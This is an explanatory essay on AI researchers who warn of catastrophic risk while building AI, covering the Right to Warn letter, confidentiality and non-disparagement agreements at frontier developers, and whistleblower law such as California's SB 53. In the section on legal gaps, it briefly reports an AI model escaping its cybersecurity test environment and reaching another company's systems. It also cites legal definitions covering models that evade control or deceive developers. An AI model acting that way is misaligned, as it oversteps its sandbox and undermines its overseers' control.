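# Building AI You Think Is Dangerous While Asking for the Right to Warn About It

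## What is the dispute about?

Some of the people who build the most advanced AI systems believe those systems could cause a catastrophe, and could even kill everyone. Some of them have also asked for contracts and laws that would let them say so in public without punishment. Critics argue that anyone who really believed these systems were so dangerous would stop building them. The argument goes back at least to 2024, and it grew much louder in September 2026.

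That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, resigned with a public warning, and two colleagues who were staying at the company backed him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do reliably what its makers intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote in a post that Axios reprinted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and was "not clearly on track" to find one. According to the technology site TechSpot, he rates the risk from current models as low but fears what may follow once AI systems start to build better versions of themselves.

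Hubinger's estimate is less unusual than it sounds. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. But Hubinger's estimate is more alarming because it covers only ten years, and the survey questions had no such limit.

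The other colleague was Samuel Marks, who leads a research team on overseeing AI systems and wrote in a personal capacity. He made the broader claim that AI developers in general believe their technology could cause extinction or a similarly bad outcome, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are more concerned. He wrote that the companies continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. Researchers can nudge a model towards better behaviour, he wrote, but they cannot robustly align it. Insofar as there is a plan, he said, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and pointed to Pacing the Frontier,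 an open letter to that effect which he had signed. He said he stays at Anthropic to do safety research because he hopes it will make extinction less likely.

### The work and the contracts

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. They train a model on very large amounts of text and other data, train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, test it, and sell access to it. Their technical staff do different parts of this work, which affects what anyone can reasonably blame them for.

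Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful. Coxon's research on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data, was a central example. Safety work, which Hubinger and Marks do, is meant to make AI systems controllable, predictable or harder to misuse. Product work turns a trained model into something customers will pay for, such as an app or a coding assistant. It doesn't necessarily make the model more capable, but the revenue helps pay for training the next one.

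Someone on an AI safety team may still do work that speeds the technology up. Carroll Wainwright, for example, worked on OpenAI's alignment team, where he co-authored the InstructGPT paper on training language models with human feedback. That method became a foundation of ChatGPT, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

Two kinds of contract limit what staff can say. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids them to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even with public facts or personal opinion. Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers who write on AI policy, stress this point in their account of the agreements that OpenAI had pressed on departing staff. If a model fails a safety test before its release, an NDA stops an engineer from revealing the result,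 and a non-disparagement agreement stops her from calling the company reckless even after newspapers have reported it.

Whistleblowing is disclosure by an insider of serious wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it. A protected disclosure is one for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate against the person who made it. Retaliation means any punishment for the disclosure, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit. Much whistleblowing is not protected. Ordinary whistleblower laws cover people who report violations of the law, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that the dangers AI staff feared in 2024 "weren't illegal yet".

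### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter of 4 June 2024, called on advanced AI companies to let current and former staff speak about risk without fear of retaliation. A few weeks earlier, the public had learned of OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing staff risked losing vested equity (shares or share-like units they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting at OpenAI, had refused to sign one, putting nearly $2 million at risk. According to AIWI, he organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge.

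Thirteen people signed the letter, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. Five were current employees and eight had left. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The only current employee who signed by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. This pattern fits the signatories' statement that some of them feared retaliation, though people can have other reasons for staying anonymous. Three eminent AI researchers from outside the companies, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

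The signatories' reasoning starts from who knows what. AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the various risks are. In 2024, the signatories wrote, the companies had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. That left current and former employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Yet confidentiality agreements stopped those employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. They therefore asked each company to commit to four principles:

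1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and it will not punish such criticism by obstructing vested equity or any other vested economic benefit.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former staff can raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
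3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former staff raise such concerns with those same bodies and with the public, so long as they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against current and former staff who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the most demanding because it covers information that an NDA would ordinarily protect. The signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it before going public. Until then, they wrote, staff should remain free to take their concerns directly to the public. Unlike the third principle, the fourth has no explicit exception for trade secrets, which is where a company has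 most to worry about. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* treats as reasonable executives' fear that staff would release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing.

OpenAI replied politely but made few commitments. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. The company also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a safety committee that included members of its board. The hotline partly meets the second principle, but it does not give staff the independent organisation they asked for, and it does not address the fourth principle.

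The signatories opened with their belief in AI's "unprecedented benefits", and they hoped that scientists, policymakers and the public could help reduce its risks to an adequate level. They did not ask anyone to stop or slow its development. Three of the seven named signatories work for frontier AI developers. Nanda still runs a research team at Google DeepMind, according to AIWI, and Ziegler and William Saunders, who had both left OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. Employees are still asking for the right to warn. In November 2026, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported that Google DeepMind staff were petitioning against a non-disparagement term that outlasts their employment.

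### The charge of inconsistency

After the posts by Hubinger and Marks, many more people began to ask why companies were racing towards a technology that its own builders think could destroy everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described this as a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and the wider public. The computer scientist Cal Newport gave it one of its angriest forms. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, accused Anthropic's staff of announcing that they were building what they took to be a weapon of mass destruction, and then of declaring that they had "no interest in stopping". The last part is unfair. Neither man declared any such thing in the posts that Newport quotes, and Marks wrote in the same thread that many staff want to slow down. But the objection does not need the exaggeration. Set out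 as an argument, it goes like this:

1. The employee believes that the systems the company is building have a serious chance of causing a catastrophe.
2. The employee's work helps the company to build those systems.
3. A person who believes that an activity carries a danger of that size ought not to help with it.
4. So the employee ought to stop doing the work.
5. A person who ought to stop an activity has no good claim to protection for criticising it while carrying on.
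6. So the employee should stop the work, and has no good claim to protection for warning about it.

Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions and the rest are premises, at least one of which a defender of the staff has to reject. Calling the result an "inconsistency" is slightly misleading, because a chemist who believes a solvent is poisonous can keep using it without contradicting herself. The conflict arises only with premise 3, a strong moral principle that makes no exception for a person whose help might reduce the danger. The reason Marks gives for staying is that this exception applies.

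The first two premises fit some people better than others. Premise 1 describes Hubinger accurately. It fits the 2024 signatories more loosely, since they listed risks from entrenched inequality to extinction, gave no probabilities and said they hoped people could manage the risks. Premise 2 is plainly true of a pretraining researcher. It is much less obviously true of someone whose job is to find dangerous behaviour in a finished model, although Wainwright's case shows how safety research can end up in a product.

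Premise 5 has a different weakness. Eight of the thirteen signatories had already left the companies they were writing about, so they had no work there left to stop. They still wanted protection, because leaving had not freed them to speak. Kokotajlo explained in May 2024 that he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining OpenAI, even though he had refused new ones when he left. The charge therefore does not defeat the demand for a right to warn, even if it succeeds against people who stay, because some of the people making that demand have already quit.

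### Three questions inside one accusation

People who call employees hypocrites for warning about the AI they help build are usually making several complaints at once. One is that it is wrong for someone who believes the work is dangerous to do it. Whether it is wrong depends on what the work contributes, what would happen if the employee left, and whether good effects can excuse taking part in something so dangerous.

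Whether the employee's demand for protection is justified is a separate question. It depends much less on the employee's virtue than on whether the public or a regulator needs the information, whether anyone else could supply it, and what secrets the company would lose through disclosure.

The dispute is also about whether the warnings are credible. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". According to the marketing theory, Anthropic and OpenAI play up the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour the largest firms. But staff see unreleased models weeks before the public does, so they may be reacting to progress that outsiders cannot yet observe. Axios had talked with dozens of insiders over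 several months and found them increasingly frightened, though it also called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Newport thinks the staff are wrong, though he does not accuse them of faking their beliefs. He thinks that AI agents built on language models cannot become superintelligent on their own.

The answers can differ. An engineer might train ever larger models because the pay is good and give no thought to making them safer. She might then discover that her company left a failed safety test out of the report it published before a launch, and send the original version to a regulator. Her work may well be wrong, and by premise 3 it is. She should still have protection, because the regulator needs the document and might never get it from anyone else. Her warning is also credible, because the regulator can compare the two versions without having to trust her. A safety researcher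 who puts the chance of extinction above 10% has a better defence of his work than she does, but he has no document to hand over, so his listeners must decide how far to trust his judgement.

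## What do employment agreements stop staff from saying?

What an employee can tell the public depends first on what she has signed. Take an invented engineer, Maya, who tests models for dangerous behaviour at a frontier AI developer. She has signed an NDA and a non-disparagement agreement, both in ordinary terms, and she would like to tell a journalist four things:

1. The company's latest model cost a third less to train because of a new way of filtering the training data, and this is how the filter works.
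2. Before release, the model gave testers useful help with making a virus more dangerous in three trials out of ten. The company has not published the result.
3. The company released its previous model too early. Maya bases this opinion on news reports and on the company's own published safety report.
4. She has signed an agreement that forbids her to criticise the company.

| Statement | NDA | Non-disparagement agreement |
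|---|---|---|
| How the filter works | Forbids it | Doesn't touch it, because it isn't criticism |
| The unpublished test result | Forbids it | Probably forbids it too, because it makes the company look bad |
| The opinion based on public facts | Doesn't touch it | Forbids it |
| The existence of the agreement | Doesn't touch it, unless the agreement is itself confidential | Doesn't touch it, if she states it neutrally |

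The first statement reveals a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide. Trade secret law would restrain Maya even if she had signed nothing. The second statement causes most of the trouble, because a typical NDA covers any non-public information an employee learns at work, whether it is evidence of a danger or a recipe for cheaper training.

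Only the non-disparagement agreement forbids the third statement. It covers more than defamation law does, because a company can sue for defamation only over a damaging falsehood, while a true statement or an honest opinion can still be disparaging.

The fourth statement affects how the public should interpret everyone else's silence, even though it looks trivial. Suppose ten safety researchers leave a company and six of them think it is reckless. Five of those six have signed non-disparagement agreements, so the public hears one complaint. Unless readers know about the agreements, they may well conclude that the other nine left without serious concerns.

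### OpenAI's exit agreement

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to accept terms that barred even the fourth statement. The way it paid staff gave it unusual leverage over them. Many earned more in Profit Participation Units, share-like claims on the company's future profits, than in salary, and they could sell the units only at sales that OpenAI organised. Business Insider reported that start-up staff usually accept a lower starting salary in the hope that their equity will one day be worth millions.

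The process began with the paperwork for new employees, which set out their units and required anyone who later left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose the units. Lawyers ordinarily use that phrase for a promise not to sue over past disputes, so the requirement looked harmless and few people gave it much thought.

The release that OpenAI gave departing employees went much further. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, according to Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story and had seen the document. "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it," she wrote, in an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

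OpenAI's separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven days, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Those employees had a week to understand long, complex documents, find a lawyer and decide whether to risk what might be most of their savings.

A departing OpenAI employee also got very little in return for signing. In an ordinary severance deal, a company pays a departing employee extra money in exchange for what she gives up. OpenAI instead made silence a condition of keeping what the employee had already earned. In Vox's reporting, quoted by Business Insider, the California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

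Because Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake, he was free to make the third and fourth of Maya's statements, criticising OpenAI on the basis of public facts and telling people what it had asked him to sign. He still could not make the first two, because his original confidentiality obligations applied. His case also helps explain why the terms stayed hidden for so long, since the people who had accepted them could not describe them without breaking them.

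OpenAI backed down within days of Piper's first report. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't if people didn't sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said it should never have been there, and called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI.

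 He also said he had not known about the provision, as Getahun, in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, reported.

Vox then published documents that cast doubt on this last claim. Altman had signed papers dated 10 April 2023 that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave the company sweeping power over former employees' units. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the documents to suggest that he did know. His signature shows that he approved the papers, but chief executives sometimes sign things they haven't read closely. The separation letter is harder to explain away, because Jason Kwon, another senior executive, had signed it, and it told departing employees in one plain sentence that they had to sign a release to keep their vested units.

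Later that month OpenAI wrote to tell its former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also said it was changing its departure process. People like Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, therefore no longer stood to lose their equity. But ordinary confidentiality obligations still covered unpublished test results. The fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter, published less than two weeks later, was meant to address that restriction.

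### Anthropic's severance terms

The row at OpenAI led people to ask what other companies had been doing. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked some employees to sign confidential non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity.

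McCandlish accepted that even this routine use conflicted with the company's mission. He wrote that Anthropic had begun to remove the terms from its standard agreements and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. He added that the company would not enforce the old terms against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

Anthropic's terms were milder than OpenAI's, since a departing employee who turned down severance still kept what she had already earned. They could still have limited what the public heard just as much, especially while people who had signed were unsure whether they could mention the terms. The promise not to enforce the old terms was about safety concerns, so it gave less reassurance to a former employee who wanted to criticise, for example, the company's lobbying or its treatment of staff, and the line between those subjects and safety isn't always clear.

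### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

Many Google DeepMind staff had to sign a non-disparagement clause to get the job, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). For some employees in Britain, the clause continued indefinitely after they left. It attracted little public attention until October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned and broke it.

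Liguori had joined in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she left over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, not out of fear that AI might turn on humanity. One of her main objections was to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. Her non-disparagement clause was broad enough to cover her opinion of this deal, even though the companies had signed it in 2021 and newspapers had written about it for years.

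She had been ready for Google to fire her for her activism, but a lawsuit worried her more. She told Breese (2026), in *Nice face of the devil*, that the real risk of "being sued by Google is different". She went ahead, and she also made her employment agreement public. Another DeepMind researcher resigned over military work the same month, and the two departures prompted colleagues in Britain to look for the clause in their own contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

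The Washington Post publicised the dispute on 3 November. Its report relied on one employment contract and interviews with two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). That is thin evidence of how many people have the clause, but Google did not deny that it existed. One of the two employees said that dozens of colleagues had joined a discussion of the contracts on an internal messaging platform, where some openly criticised the clause and others posted emoji alluding to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, according to the Polish technology site Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026).

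Google replied that it does not enforce such restrictions against former employees, and an executive told staff in Britain the same. The company said it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and that staff could raise problems through internal channels. It had also changed its contracts for new hires but left existing contracts as they were.

New hires will be free to criticise Google once they leave. People who left under an old contract are still formally bound by its ban on criticism, but Google has given an assurance that it won't enforce it. Current employees have gained the least. Google's assurance covers people who criticise it after leaving, and the change for new hires, as Spider's Web describes it, removed only the part of the ban that continued after employment. The first principle of the Right to Warn letter asks companies to let staff criticise them publicly, but neither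 step allows this for people who still work at DeepMind.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that Google was looking to amend its existing contracts as well. The article does not quote Google on this, and the company may not follow through. It also describes a coming union vote among the 1,200 staff of DeepMind's London office. The organisers mainly want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, but DeepMind's lawyers argue that a union there could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. If the lawyers are right, a union would probably have no formal say over the clause either.

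Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no such restrictive clause at any other frontier AI developer. That fits with the changes OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024, but the comparison is her own, and companies rarely publish their employment contracts. She also objected that the clause should not cover her at all, saying "Criticism is not disparagement." She has a point in everyday English, where to disparage something usually means to belittle it. In a contract, though, the meaning depends on how the document defines the word and how a court reads it, so an employee can't be sure whether calling a safety test inadequate would count as disparagement.

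### How a clause can silence people even if no court would enforce it

Google's critics and defenders both have reason to doubt that a court would enforce the clause. British law, for example, voids a term to the extent that it would block a protected disclosure. So staff may seem to be worrying about nothing.

But Maya has to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled. Suppose she has left her company, and a lawyer tells her that a judge would probably throw out the clause. She thinks there is a 2% chance that the company will sue, and that defending herself would cost £500,000. Her expected cost is £10,000, but for most people a 2% chance of ruin is much worse than a certain bill for that amount. Almost all the benefit of her warning would go to other people, so she may stay silent even if she would win the case and the company never intended to sue.

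Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity is reassuring about what happened to people who refused to sign or spoke out. Nobody can count the warnings that other former employees withheld, and the statement is much weaker evidence about them, because OpenAI had no reason to take equity from people who kept quiet for fear of losing it.

A promise not to enforce a clause lowers the risk. A company would look terrible if it used a clause it had publicly disowned, and a former employee could cite the promise in her defence. But she would be doing so in the lawsuit she had hoped to avoid. She would also have to judge whether the promise covered what she wanted to say, and whether the company would still honour it under new management or if her criticism was more damaging than it had expected. Deleting the clause removes these questions, which is why DeepMind's staff are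 asking for deletion.

One DeepMind employee drew a stronger conclusion, telling the Post in a remark that The A.V. Club reprinted, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." That may be right, but lawyers also reuse old templates, and a term can survive for years because nobody senior has looked at it. McCandlish described Anthropic's terms as standard. Either way, employees face the same choice, because they see the wording and not the reason for it.

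Liguori, however, spoke before Google had given its assurance, so the clause did not silence everyone. She now tells others, in Ette Media's interview *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026), that "our perception of the boundaries" differs from the real ones. But people who obey a clause go unnoticed, so one famous exception is weak evidence that it has little effect.

Better evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by the economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr, examines what happened when California, New Jersey and Illinois restricted the use of NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment. The laws took effect in 2019 and 2020. The paper uses reviews from Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers anonymously, and compares changes in reviews in the three states with changes elsewhere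 over the same period. This helps separate the effect of the laws from anything that made workers across the country more or less critical.

They found that the laws led workers to share more negative information about their employers. Some workers had probably been holding back before, even on a site that did not publish their names, since workplaces in those three states are unlikely to have got worse just as the laws took effect. The "externalities" of the title are the harm this silence does to people who never signed anything, such as a job seeker who accepts a job she would have turned down had she known more.

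The study supports the general claim that confidentiality terms suppress criticism, but it is weaker evidence about DeepMind. The laws followed a national campaign against sexual harassment, which may have affected those three states more than others. They also changed what employers could lawfully demand, so the study does not isolate the effect of a clause that was already unenforceable. And a Glassdoor reviewer risks much less than an AI researcher who speaks under her own name, in a small field, about one of the richest companies in the world, which suggests that the effect on AI staff could be larger.

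### The companies' case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, and several of them should appeal most to people who think AI is dangerous.

The most familiar reason for confidentiality is commercial. A developer may spend a fortune finding out which training methods work, and a competitor could learn the answer almost for free from a departing engineer. This secrecy can also serve safety. If advances in capabilities spread instantly between companies, a careful developer could never gain a lead that it might use to slow down and test.

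A second reason is the security of model weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that make up a model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can often remove its safeguards with a little more training. Details about where a company stores the weights, who can access them and which defences are weak are therefore nearly as sensitive as the weights themselves.

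Some safety findings are dangerous to publish. Maya's test showed that a model could help someone make a virus more dangerous. A full account would include the questions that got past the safeguards and the model's answers, so publishing it would give the same help to anyone who wanted it.

The last reason is candour. People who investigate a failure need to be able to write down half-formed worries, admit mistakes and disagree with their managers. If they expect their memos to reach a newspaper, they will write less, and the company will know less about its own models. Early findings can also mislead. The result in three of Maya's ten trials might come from a faulty test, and a second round might find nothing. Spider's Web makes a related point about the protest at DeepMind, which is that criticising her employer does not make an employee impartial, and she may misread a risk or lack the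 wider context.

Together these reasons make a strong case for an NDA that covers Maya's first statement, including after she leaves, but a weaker case for covering her second. The questions and answers are the dangerous part, so the company can require her to protect those and still let her report that the model failed and how often. Candour is a better reason to keep the result inside the company while colleagues check it than to keep it there forever. It is also a weaker reason to forbid a confidential report to a regulator than to forbid a leak to the press. The Right to Warn letter accepts much of this, since it agrees that staff should use an adequate anonymous process before going public.

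None of the four reasons supports a ban on the third statement. An opinion about public facts doesn't reveal training methods, model weights, instructions for making a weapon or the contents of internal memos. The four reasons don't support hiding the existence of an agreement either. A company can protect its secrets by suing anyone who reveals them, so it doesn't also need to threaten to take away her vested equity.

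Non-disparagement clauses need a different argument, and some have a reasonable one. Suppose an employee and her manager have fallen out badly. The company pays her a settlement, and both sides promise not to attack each other in public. She has had legal advice, she gets something new in return, and the quarrel is of little interest to anyone else. This agreement seems to harm no one. A company can also reasonably expect some loyalty from people it still employs, and a product team would be hard to run if its members regularly denounced the product.

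This argument is weaker for public dangers than for private disputes, because the people harmed by silence about a public danger are outside the company and never agreed to the silence. The first principle of the Right to Warn letter fits this distinction, since it would lift the ban on criticism only for risk-related concerns. A company could still settle personal disputes quietly, but it would have to let former employees, and sometimes current ones, tell the public that its safety tests are poor.

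An agreement like this would name what Maya must protect: training methods, weights, security arrangements and the dangerous details of tests. It would let her tell a regulator that a model had failed a test, and mention the agreement to anyone. Her company could still keep secret nearly everything it has a good reason to.

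## Which warnings does the law protect?

Suppose Maya decides to report her unpublished test, in which the model gave useful help with making a virus more dangerous. Her legal protection depends less on the size of the danger than on what she reports and whom she tells. Most whistleblower laws protect employees who report that their employer has broken a law, either to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company. AI staff often want to tell the public about a danger that breaks no law, which meets neither condition.

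Dangerous conduct can easily be legal when a technology is new. Bullock and Arnold, in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), imagine a company whose safety tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Because competitors are about to overtake it, the company releases the model with added safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get around, and misdescribes the tests in public. Bullock and Arnold judged it "highly uncertain" that any of this was illegal. A prosecutor might find a suitable charge after a disaster, but that is little help to an employee who wants to prevent one.

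Something similar has since happened. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment, used a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

Trade secret law has the same gap. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal statute, gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the AI law think tank LawAI, explains that this immunity applies only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If Maya gives an official the details of a failed test and no law has been broken, she can't rely on it. The First Amendment doesn't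 help her much either, because it restrains the government and leaves private companies largely free to fire people for what they say.

### California's general law

Most frontier AI developers are headquartered in California, so section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code is the most important whistleblower law for their staff. It covers employees in every industry. To be protected, an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. She may report it to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

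Two details in the wording of California Labor Code section 1102.5 are useful to AI staff. The section applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties" (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Labor Code*, 2026). This matters to a safety tester, whose job is to report problems, because in some states her employer could argue that she was only doing her job and so was not a whistleblower. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a best-practice guide, warns that states don't protect this kind of speech consistently. Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish someone because it believes she "may disclose" information (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024), so a company can't avoid the law by firing her before she reports anything.

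In California, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the state can fine the employer up to $10,000 for each violation. The state also presumes that a punishment is retaliation if it comes within 90 days of the report, although the employer can rebut this. The state's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline and must keep callers' identities confidential during the first review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

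The section strongly protects the people and reports it covers. But it leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to attack and test their models, and dangers that break no law. Courts sometimes fill such gaps by ruling that a dismissal violated public policy. An employee can rarely predict whether a court would do this for her, so the possibility won't reassure her much before she speaks.

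### What SB 53 added

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, lets some AI staff report a danger without having to show that it is illegal. The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limit it to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples, though that list may well be out of date. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use, so staff who don't work on training may not know whether the law covers their employer.

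The danger they report must come from a "catastrophic risk". According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
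- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Maya's virus result could meet this definition. A model equally good at helping terrorists with conventional explosives would not, however many people it endangered. Nor would a model that carried out an enormous cyberattack on a person's instructions, because the definition covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. The definition also excludes slower harms, such as the entrenched inequality that the Right to Warn signatories mentioned.

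Only a "covered employee" may report a catastrophic risk under this law. A covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, theft of model weights that causes harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Maya probably qualifies because she tests models for dangerous behaviour. A pretraining researcher probably doesn't. LawAI thinks a broad reading could cover many of a company's staff, including anyone who helps keep the model weights secure, while a narrow reading might cover only part of the safety team. An employee may have to go to court to learn which reading applies.

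A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. According to the text of the law on FindLaw, her employer may not enter into or use a contract to stop her. So if Maya is covered and has reasonable cause to think the danger is catastrophic, an NDA could no longer lawfully keep her from giving her test result to the attorney general.

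If her employer fires her anyway, Maya has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her for legitimate reasons even if she had said nothing, so a plausible excuse isn't enough. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must weigh the "chilling effect" the company's conduct might have on other staff. If Maya wins, she can recover her lawyers' fees.

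The fine is at most $10,000, which is too small to worry a large developer. Other violations of SB 53 can cost a company up to $1 million. A lawsuit for damages, and the publicity around it, would probably deter the company more than the $10,000 fine.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made a report every month on what they are doing about it, and share reports and responses every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone the report accuses. Like OpenAI's hotline, the channel meets only part of the second principle in the Right to Warn letter because it is internal.

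A report that reaches the attorney general may still not lead to action. LawAI points out that he has no clear mandate to intervene against a danger that breaks no law. California also exempts these reports from its public records law, though from 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary. An employee could follow every rule and still see her company release the model, while the public learned of her warning a year later as part of a total in that summary.

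### The fight over the late amendments

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but amendments in early September 2025 narrowed this to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and an expert group convened by the governor had recommended protecting them and other third parties.

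Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that sponsored the bill, defended the compromise to the Public Press. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers, and that companies had a real interest in their trade secrets. His argument would be stronger if the law protected disclosures to journalists or rivals, but an official who receives a confidential report has no use for a cheaper training method. Covering more people does make misuse of the law and leaks from government offices more likely, but the requirement of reasonable cause already excludes the weakest reports.

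SB 53 protects warnings made before harm occurs, because a covered employee may report a danger that results from a foreseeable risk, and a risk is something that hasn't happened yet. The Public Press overstated one of its criticisms when it wrote, in a table in its article, that the law does not protect these warnings. The confusion seems to come from the definition of a critical safety incident, most of which requires actual harm. That definition helps to decide who is covered, but a covered employee doesn't have to wait for an incident before reporting a danger.

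A better criticism is that staff have to estimate the size of a disaster before they know whether they may report it. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy compared this to needing "a crystal ball". That is a little unfair, since staff need only reasonable cause, not proof that 51 people will die. But a cautious engineer who thinks an accident might kill 20 people, or 200, cannot be sure the law protects her, and LawAI expects this uncertainty to keep some people quiet.

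Some other laws set a lower threshold. Federal law protects railway workers who report hazardous safety conditions, even if those conditions don't break a rule. New York protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and Illinois has a similar standard. An AI researcher in New York may therefore have better protection than one doing the same job in San Francisco.

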